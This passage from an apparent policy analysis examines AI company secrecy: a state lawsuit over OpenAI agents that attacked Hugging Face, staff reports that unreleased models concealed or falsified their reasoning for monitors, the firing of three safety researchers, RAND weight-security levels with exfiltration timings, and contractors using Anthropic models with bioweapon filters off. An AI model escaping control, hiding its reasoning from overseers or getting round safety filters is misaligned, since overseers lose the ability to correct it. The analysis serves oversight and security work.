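The gap between the 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list in October and the 80 or more in the complaint may also be smaller than it looks. The two counts could use different definitions, and one published incident could cover many separate episodes. Some of the 80 may have been trivial. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI published the worst cases or only the ones that other people were likely to discover.

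The state and OpenAI even describe the July discovery differently. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned about its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face the next day. A court could resolve this fairly easily by comparing the alert logs with the companies' messages. Fifteen states had already demanded the preservation of evidence about the break-in, according to The Next Web, which was sensible given how many documents Volkswagen's employees deleted.

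The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief." OpenAI may have had lawful reasons for some redactions, such as protecting confidential legal advice or details of unfixed security flaws. A judge can read disputed documents in private and decide which reasons are valid.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

Eight days after the lawsuit, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described worries about unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said some of these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and some had concealed their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Several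 employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger, and staff feared they would put profits first.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic said it had, for example, delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more security work.

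The article is good evidence that the fears are widespread enough for a reporter to find two dozen people who know about them, but it only weakly supports a claim of suppression. The sources are anonymous, which is understandable at companies that can fire them (OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a separate dispute), but readers can't tell how many had seen test results themselves. Nobody in the article accuses a manager of hiding a particular result, and leaders at both companies have warned publicly that development is moving too fast. The details of which model did what, in which test, and how often remain private.

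Some insiders favor keeping the most advanced models inside the companies and letting outsiders use them only through limited products. That might prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would also leave fewer people able to check the companies' claims. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release.

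### Which secrets were justified, and who could check

*On closed-door AI safety research* accepts withholding details that people could misuse, such as a working method for bypassing a public model's safeguards, and briefly delaying early results that readers would probably misunderstand. Keeping a commercial advantage or avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker reason to withhold a finding that other people need to protect themselves.

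By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to withhold technical details of the Hugging Face break-in until the affected companies had repaired their systems. It's hard to see a similar reason for its silence about the wiki edits, which were already on the open web. OpenAI could have said that its agents were responsible without explaining how they made the edits. DeepMind's embargo seems defensible for commercial methods but not for evidence that a model in use is unsafe. A forecast of job losses gives nobody a dangerous capability, so OpenAI would need another reason to withhold one, such as doubts about its quality. Privacy could justify destroying a child's data, but Meta would still need to keep an anonymous record of the danger.

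Each of these judgments depends on facts that the companies mostly control. A data protection authority could decide whether the law required Meta to delete the German interview, if someone could still establish what it contained. Outside economists could assess an unpublished OpenAI paper if they had the same data. Nobody outside Google has an obvious right to read a paper that DeepMind has delayed. The essay suggests audits under confidentiality agreements, in which a third party would see all of a company's safety research without publishing it. It also points to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Members could use the forum to warn competitors quickly, but they all have similar reasons to avoid bad publicity.

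For the agent incidents, METR and Redwood Research had the expertise to judge OpenAI's conduct but could examine only a week of events. California's attorney general can demand records from the whole period, but the office began investigating only after the damage was done and says it still hasn't received most of what it asked for. An evaluator could judge a company's conduct better if its contract let it choose the period it studied and read the original alerts, including those staff had dismissed.

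## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in. The three say OpenAI punished them for working with outside researchers or speaking up about safety. OpenAI says they broke clear rules and that safety concerns played no part in the firings. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information.

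### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's first statement said the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures." According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, a week later, the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not connect the firings to METR. The company also said the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

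OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A research leader wrote in an October 7 memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI reportedly began investigating after a September 1 story in The Information, a technology publication. The story described a design used in OpenAI's Astra model that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal,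 an encrypted messaging app. The staff suspected the researchers of giving details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to delete themselves.

Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face review, so some contact with him could have been authorized. But permission to discuss one incident wouldn't normally cover the design of an unrelated model. Nobody has published the messages, and some may no longer exist. The subject of the alleged leak is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may not be the same as the design of a model.

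### The researchers' account

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they were the source of the story in The Information and say they kept to "the working norms of the time."

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He says the company gave this reason only verbally, without specifying what he had said or when, and that talking to METR was his job. METR declined to comment to NPR.

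Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations," which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies ever doing so.

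Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never finished doing so. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece with two co-authors, adds that Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they are giving one side's case. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed or denied this account.

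OpenAI says the three broke its policies, and they say they followed its norms. These accounts could both be true if safety staff routinely talked to outsiders in ways that the written rules forbade. Bunn and Sagan found that staff and managers at nuclear sites bend security rules that get in the way of their work. If that happened here, the important question is whether OpenAI treated everyone who did it the same way. Wang's case depends instead on whether she opened the email by mistake.

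### The White House accord

Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge, along with executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which presumably means it is not legally binding. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it a great idea to give evaluators employee-like access.

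Koch and the co-authors say OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. But a company can promise to work with an evaluator and still decide which employees may speak to it and about what. Nolan says OpenAI is distinguishing between sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing. The company also says it remains committed to outside evaluators, so the firings alone don't show that it broke the accord.

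The dates don't show that the accord was connected to the firings either. The story that reportedly set off the investigation appeared four weeks before the signing, and security staff were asking to see phones in September. The timing matters more for how other employees understood the news, because they had just heard their company promise more openness and METR's access was already a political issue. Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to Altman on September 9 about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behavior.

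### Congress asks for the reasons

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. Such a letter has no legal force by itself, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

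California had issued a subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both concern wider questions, and nothing public indicates that either covers the firings. Press reports from October don't mention a lawsuit by the three researchers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks California law probably doesn't protect disclosures to private safety organizations, which might make a retaliation claim difficult.

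The reports also don't mention any new OpenAI rule on how staff may talk to evaluators. This is a little surprising, because the three researchers called for well-defined procedures in their letter, and the research leader wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

### How a leak can resemble safety work

A security team trying to prevent another case like Linwei Ding's looks for private channels, unusual access and contact with people outside the company. An employee who takes a dangerous finding to an evaluator may show all of these signs. The table sets out how this problem applies to the disputed conduct at OpenAI. Its explanations are possibilities, not findings about the three researchers.

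| What security staff might see | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearing messages to an outside researcher | A habit of keeping chats private | Hiding a leak | Very little, once both phones have deleted them |
| Frequent calls with an evaluator | The employee is the evaluator's contact | The employee reveals more than the company agreed to | Written terms for the contact |
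| Documents shared for work with other companies | A joint safety commitment | Helping a competitor | The version sent, compared with the original |
| Opening an executive's email | Old access that nobody removed | Spying on management | The dated request to IT and the time the employee reported the mistake |

In three of the four rows, an ordinary record could clear an innocent person. The exception is disappearing messages, because once they are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

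The subject of the September story makes the problem harder. Korbak had worked on finding out why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. If the new design was the cause, as the story implied, explaining the safety problem would also reveal a commercial secret. An outside expert might learn a lot from hearing only that people could no longer follow as much of the model's reasoning, but would probably need to know the cause to judge whether the company could fix the problem.

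### The case for strict confidentiality

OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. Ding had been convicted less than a year before the dismissals, and OpenAI's staff had found the hidden recorder just one day before. If OpenAI made an exception for anyone who claimed a safety purpose, a thief could claim one too. Even an honest researcher can misjudge what a competitor or foreign government could do with a technical detail, and the company can't take the detail back once it gets out.

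Outside groups may also have weaker security than the company, and anybody can call a group a safety organization. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect unauthorized disclosures to such groups, but he withholds judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers.

Perhaps the best argument is that evaluators depend on confidentiality. A company will let METR read internal records only if it expects its secrets to stay within the agreed group. If staff pass on whatever they think an evaluator should know, executives may give evaluators less access. A rule meant to protect secrets could therefore be one reason outside review is possible.

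OpenAI may also have innocent reasons for its silence about the details. Describing the leak could reveal more of the secret, and employers often avoid discussing former staff in public. Neither reason explains why Korbak says he received nothing in writing, since he presumably already knew whatever he had told METR.

### The case that the firings silence others

Employees who don't know which act led to a dismissal have to avoid anything that might have caused it. If OpenAI had said that someone sent a particular kind of design document to an unapproved person, other employees could avoid doing that and keep talking to evaluators. Instead, they know that the company fired METR's technical contact and that he says it was for how he talked to METR. A cautious colleague might now answer METR's questions through a lawyer, or not volunteer anything.

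The loss could be serious even if few people change their behavior, because only a few know about a dangerous finding at first. Evaluators also need staff to tell them where to look. An employee who suggested asking about the May warnings could have helped METR and Redwood more than another week of access to the July records.

Raising concerns internally doesn't always work. Citing The New York Times, the House Democrats wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

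In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post by thezvi, recounts Aschenbrenner's claims that he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security, and that interviewers had asked about his team's loyalty before he was fired. thezvi concluded that OpenAI was treating the raising of concerns as a threat. That is a critic's reading of Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but current staff may well remember his firing when they see three more researchers leave over contact with outsiders.

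OpenAI seems to have tolerated a lot of public criticism, which is some evidence against a general purge of critics. In September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about slowing the development of advanced AI, and there is no sign that the company has fired anyone for signing. But OpenAI could tolerate critical opinions and still frighten people out of sharing the evidence that evaluators need.

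The dismissals also did not stop staff from talking to outsiders. The anonymous sources who described fears about unreleased models spoke to a reporter in November, after the firings. If staff come to think that talking to a reporter is safer than talking to an evaluator, the company has less control over its secrets than before.

### Rules that could tell the two apart

OpenAI could give every employee who works with an evaluator written permission that names the evaluator, the subject and the dates. If Korbak had such a document, a reviewer could compare it with what he told METR. If he didn't, OpenAI had assigned him to talk to outsiders without defining the limits of that job, and he could easily have made an honest mistake. Ding could not have cited any comparable permission.

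The permission needs an agreed scope, preferably defined by subject instead of by a list of documents. For example, staff might be free to tell METR anything about how well they can monitor a model, including results that managers consider misleading, while METR could read about the model's design only on a company computer. A company that sets the scope alone can leave out weeks that would embarrass it, so the evaluator should be able to request a wider scope and say publicly if the company refuses.

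Work conversations should also leave a record. A company could provide a messaging channel for approved contacts and forbid disappearing messages about work. Staff would be unlikely to speak freely if their managers could read everything, so someone outside management should hold the messages and open them only on a specific suspicion. The records would help the company catch leaks and protect wrongly accused employees. Keeping them would be much less intrusive than asking people to unlock their personal phones.

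Before firing anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator, the company should show its evidence to a reviewer who doesn't report to the managers involved. The reviewer could ask which rule the employee broke, what harm followed and whether colleagues had done the same without punishment. OpenAI already had bodies that might do this. In 2024 it cited an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The three researchers addressed their letter to that committee, but only after losing their jobs. Board members share the company's interest in avoiding embarrassment, so an outside lawyer or retired judge would probably be more credible.

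The employee should then receive the reasons in writing, even if the company keeps them from the public. In Wang's case, the reviewer would mostly need the request to IT and the email logs, and might finish in an afternoon. Balesni's case would take longer, because the reviewer would have to compare the documents he shared with the originals and decide whether he had removed enough.

These rules would do little against a trusted contact who deliberately gives an evaluator, or someone posing as one, more than the permission allows. They also wouldn't help an employee whose finding falls outside the agreed scope and whose managers refuse to widen it. Such an employee would need a legal right to report the finding to someone the company doesn't choose.

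## Access limits and logs that protect model weights

Most of the secrets in the Ding, Alfozan and OpenAI cases could be passed on in a document or a conversation, but model weights are far too large for that, so a company has several chances to stop a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, is the founding proposal for using those chances. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

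RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak isn't always a theft, so these cases don't contradict the International AI Safety Report.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines each level by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

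| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only some staff can reach the weights, and a log records who did |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and nobody can edit the log |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Few copies, few authorized people, two-person approval, restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat program |
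| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits outgoing data, a day's wait before sensitive code changes |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

The first two levels are mostly standard good practice. A company that stops at the second has no real plan for threats from its own staff, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks at that level. Nobody could reach the fifth level in 2024 because some of the necessary hardware didn't exist.

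RAND intended the levels as a guide for matching defenses to attackers, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about almost everything at the top. Some said the third level would stop anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Fewer people, fewer copies

Researchers sometimes copy weights to another server for convenience, and one forgotten copy can make protecting the others useless. At RAND's third security level, a company keeps its copies in a few central places. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

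RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection that releases little data. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. Nobody would have permanent access. These numbers are judgments, and the experts disagreed about them more than about most things. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people is cut to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impossible.

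The disagreement matters less if authorized people can use the weights without being able to read them. Most work with a model doesn't require seeing the file, just as a customer can use a chatbot without ever touching its weights. RAND describes three ways to arrange this:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked. The checking is difficult, because a function that returns a single number from the model looks harmless but could eventually return all of them.
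- Staff run any code they like on a secure server, but the server sends out very little data.
- Staff work freely in a room with no outside connections, and guards make sure that no electronic storage enters or leaves.

### How long a model takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. In 2024, some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. Sending out a terabyte at 10 megabits a second takes about 9 days, which gives a security team a fair chance to notice. At 1 gigabit a second it takes a little over 2 hours, which may be too short for the team to notice on a Saturday night.

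A thief may not need the whole file, though. A compressed copy can work nearly as well as the original, and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous enough in some models. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the model were a tenth of its real size or smaller. The table compares the two sizes, and its last three rows use RAND's example limits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of that |
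|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers, all taking part | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour in total | 285 years | 29 years |

The monthly quota protects well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against someone who controls many accounts. It also fits badly with another of RAND's examples, a cap on total output of 1% of the model's size per year. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. A company that sets quotas per person also needs to check their total against the cap.

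RAND's experts disagreed about limiting how much data can leave a server that holds model weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Who is right probably depends on what the server is for. A research server with a few dozen users can manage with little outgoing data, but a public chatbot can't. At its fourth security level, RAND suggests limiting total outgoing data to perhaps 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, or about 12 million answers of 4 kilobytes each, which a popular chatbot could use up in a day. RAND acknowledges that setting the threshold needs more research.

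### What a second signature is worth

RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Anthropic announced similar plans in October 2024, under which staff would get only temporary access to weights after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic listed two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data among the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025.

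Two-person approval is easy to overrate because approvers may not read every request. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people with access would make a bad request, and that approvers accept 1 request in 10 without reading it. Requiring approval then cuts the risk tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The risk would fall a thousandfold, to one in a million, only if honest approvers caught every bad request, so that a theft needed two bad people.

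Even a tenfold reduction assumes that approvers who read a bad request will recognize it. If they miss half of those, 55% of bad requests get through, and the second signature cuts the risk by less than half. They could easily miss that many, because a dishonest engineer can ask for access that the job requires, as Ding's job at Google did. A third approver may help less than expected if each one assumes that another has read the request.

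The calculation depends on how often approvers sign requests without reading them, which a company can measure and reduce. Security staff could occasionally send a test request that ought to be refused and count how many approvers sign it. If only 1 request in 100 went through unread, and approvers who read the rest caught every bad one, the risk would fall a hundredfold. The company should also choose the approver rather than let the requester pick one. Ding got a former intern to scan his badge, and someone in that position might sign a request just as readily.

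RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example by opening the files through a different program. Its fourth level also requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other people can see the change and block it.

Two-person approval probably prevents the theft of model weights better than it prevents the suppression of dangerous findings, because a colleague who approves a theft usually gains nothing from it.

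### Logs that somebody reads

An audit log deters people only if they expect someone to review it and can't change it themselves. RAND's second security level requires a log that allows new entries but no edits. At the third level, security staff read samples of the log, and software checks for unusual activity such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. The fourth level requires the log to be sent through one-way hardware to a separate network, so that even an administrator can't rewrite it.

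Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads, but the company didn't find the main series until after he resigned. Anthropic hopes to avoid this kind of failure with a plan it calls "eyes on everything." By January 1, 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI models that search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, including both people and AI models. This could catch patterns that no human would have time to find. But nearly everyone it flags will be innocent, so people still have to check each alarm before anyone is accused.

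It also matters who can search the records and whether executives appear in them. At RAND's fourth security level, every employee should know how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

Besides logs, the third level of RAND's insider-threat program calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Staff also learn how to report suspicious behavior.

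It also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. Many of its experts believed decoys don't work, but Anthropic still included them in its 2024 plans. Decoys are less likely than most warning signs to flag honest employees, who have little reason to open a file on a server that no employee is supposed to use.

### Why know-how is harder to contain

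Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same kind of five-level scheme to "algorithmic insights," meaning techniques and design know-how, known to AI staff, that make AI systems substantially better. Such insights are worth stealing because they save computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance.

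Such knowledge exists in code, chat messages, documents and people's heads, and some of it takes up very little data. At a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, transferring a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, but transferring a one-page description of a training method (about 3 kilobytes) would take under half a minute. An employee could also explain the method to someone in person.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which know-how can leak. The experts they consulted rated those that go through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Many of these leaks are unintentional, as when a researcher says too much in a conference talk.

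The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving people only the knowledge their work requires, so that few know a whole technique. At the lower security levels, this is ordinary good practice. At the top two, it could mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and conversation, possibly with the government's help. A company may reasonably choose a lower level for its know-how than for its weights. However, someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

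Compartmentalization can make dangerous findings easier to hide, because when fewer people know how a model works, fewer can notice that a result is missing from a report. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the guaranteed readership of its complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was both important for judging risk and too sensitive to share so widely. This seems a fair compromise, because 200 informed readers still make it hard for anyone to leave something out unnoticed, though ten would be too few.

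### What the companies promise about insiders

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and finds that most require stronger protection only once a model becomes dangerous enough to cross a set threshold. A company may therefore have promised good protection against insiders without yet having to provide it.

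Anthropic's security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, openly excludes some insiders, and a May 2025 revision excluded more. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered ordinary employees but not "sophisticated insiders." The term is a little misleading, because it included anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, even without special skill or a foreign sponsor. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

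The change therefore left out the people who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the danger it had in mind at this level required many people to use a model without working safeguards, and a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to lead to that than theft was. Second, only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the model.

The first reason has some force, although a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. The second is weaker, because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a plainer explanation in its risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote. It wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

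In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends much stronger controls for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams. These controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and should keep even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

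Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate large teams' research as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a major hardening of its internal systems is July 1, 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time that automation arrives, but on these dates the hardening could come several months after the automation.

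Delaney and colleagues cite shorter passages from the other two companies. OpenAI's framework says that safeguards must withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external." That sentence makes no exception for people with high access, but it doesn't specify how many staff may be authorized or limit outgoing data. The passage from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework concerns important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, so it is more about the model's behavior than about employees.

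The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires signatories to protect against insider threats. According to Delaney and colleagues, California and New York make companies follow the safety plans they publish but set no minimum standard for those plans. A company there could leave its most privileged insiders out of its plan and still comply with it.

### What outsiders have been able to check

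*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an internet forum, argues that Anthropic was failing to meet even the narrower standard. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post points out must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run data centers for other businesses, so some of their employees may be much closer to a customer's weights than an ordinary corporate spy would be. The argument is a good reason to ask how Anthropic guards against its suppliers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has taken weights. The "probably" in the title is appropriate because an outsider can't know for certain whether Anthropic is meeting its commitments.

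An incident in April 2026 shows a risk that controls on weights don't address. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them for work they hadn't been assigned. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. They took no weights, but for someone who wants a model's help with one dangerous task, two weeks of unfiltered use may be nearly as useful as a stolen copy.

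Anthropic stopped the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned from an outside tip, as Google had in Ding's case, and by then the flaw had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic described the incident in its August 2026 risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can request an outside review of such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted with disapproval that the Trust had not done so for this one. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether a determined employee could take the weights.

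Delaney and colleagues propose that companies tell regulators roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights of older models that are still highly capable. Companies would also report who can use models with reduced safety filters, and what happened when testers acted as an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. A regulator could then compare these numbers with RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20, and ask for an explanation if 600 people could copy a model.

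### Vetting and its costs

Even with access limits, a company has to trust a small group of people, and several proposals call for checking them more thoroughly. For its fourth level, RAND recommends a program like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting for sensitive AI work among the tasks that need cooperation between companies and government. This makes sense, since an employer can't search intelligence files to find out whether someone is a foreign agent.

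Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that even excellent vetting would miss some agents. Repeated screening is better suited than checks at hiring to catching people who turn against their employer later, but it is more intrusive. An employee who has done nothing wrong might have to answer questions about debts or a divorce twice a year. Delaney and colleagues accept that employment and privacy law may restrict companies from publishing even totals, such as how many people they flagged. Authorizing fewer people to work with the weights would reduce the number who need this screening. If only 100 of 3,000 employees have that access, the other 2,900 don't need the same scrutiny.

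Nationality is an especially poor basis for exclusion. A citizenship rule would have stopped none of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study, who were all Americans. The study covered only Americans, so it can't show whether foreigners are more or less likely to spy. Such a rule would also keep many good researchers out of AI companies, including people who work on safety.

The concern behind the idea is real, because some governments threaten people through relatives who still live in the country, and RAND gives examples. But an employee threatened this way is a victim who needs help, and fear of losing the job would be a strong reason to keep quiet. Delaney and colleagues suggest confidential channels for staff who think someone is targeting them, which would protect the company better than treating them as suspects.

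The objection about research speed is harder to answer, because a security review before each sensitive action can cause long delays. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and so breaks RAND's third-level rules. Safety researchers would therefore be among the people most affected. They could work in an isolated room, or the company could build them safer tools, but both options take time and money, and a team under pressure to launch might drop the research instead.

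In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and was running work on them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It gave no figure, and it had paid less attention to the physical security such systems would need. It plans to isolate some of the systems that run finished models, and to do so fairly soon. These are easier to isolate than research systems because they only have to take in questions and send out answers, while researchers keep changing what they need from the weights.

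## Trial registration in medicine and a fixed record of AI tests

The logs that protect model weights record actions, such as opening or copying a file, but people often suppress a dangerous finding by not doing something. If an evaluation team never runs a pathogen test, or runs it and doesn't report the result, the log may contain nothing unusual. A later reviewer would notice the gap only by comparing the log with a list of expected tests written beforehand.

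Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. A company could run several trials and publish only the ones that made its drug look good, and doctors couldn't tell how many others it had run. Medicine responded by having researchers register each trial before it began and name the main outcome they would measure, so that others could see if a result was missing or altered.

### The antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

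The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, knew about trials that never reached the journals. It receives the plans for trials before they start, and companies seeking approval must report the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what doctors could read about them in journals.

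| FDA's view of the trial | Published with that result | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | does not apply | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) would have appeared positive. By the FDA's count, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

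Turner's group couldn't tell whether sponsors had held papers back or journals had rejected them. For AI, the 11 trials published in a misleading form are as important as the 22 that were never published. A check for missing articles would not have caught any of the 11, because finding the problem required comparing each article with the FDA's account of the same trial.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Six of the other eight negative trials remained unpublished. The last two appeared only in a combined analysis, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and found a positive result. Readers had to reach the fifth page of the results to learn that each trial had failed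 on its own.

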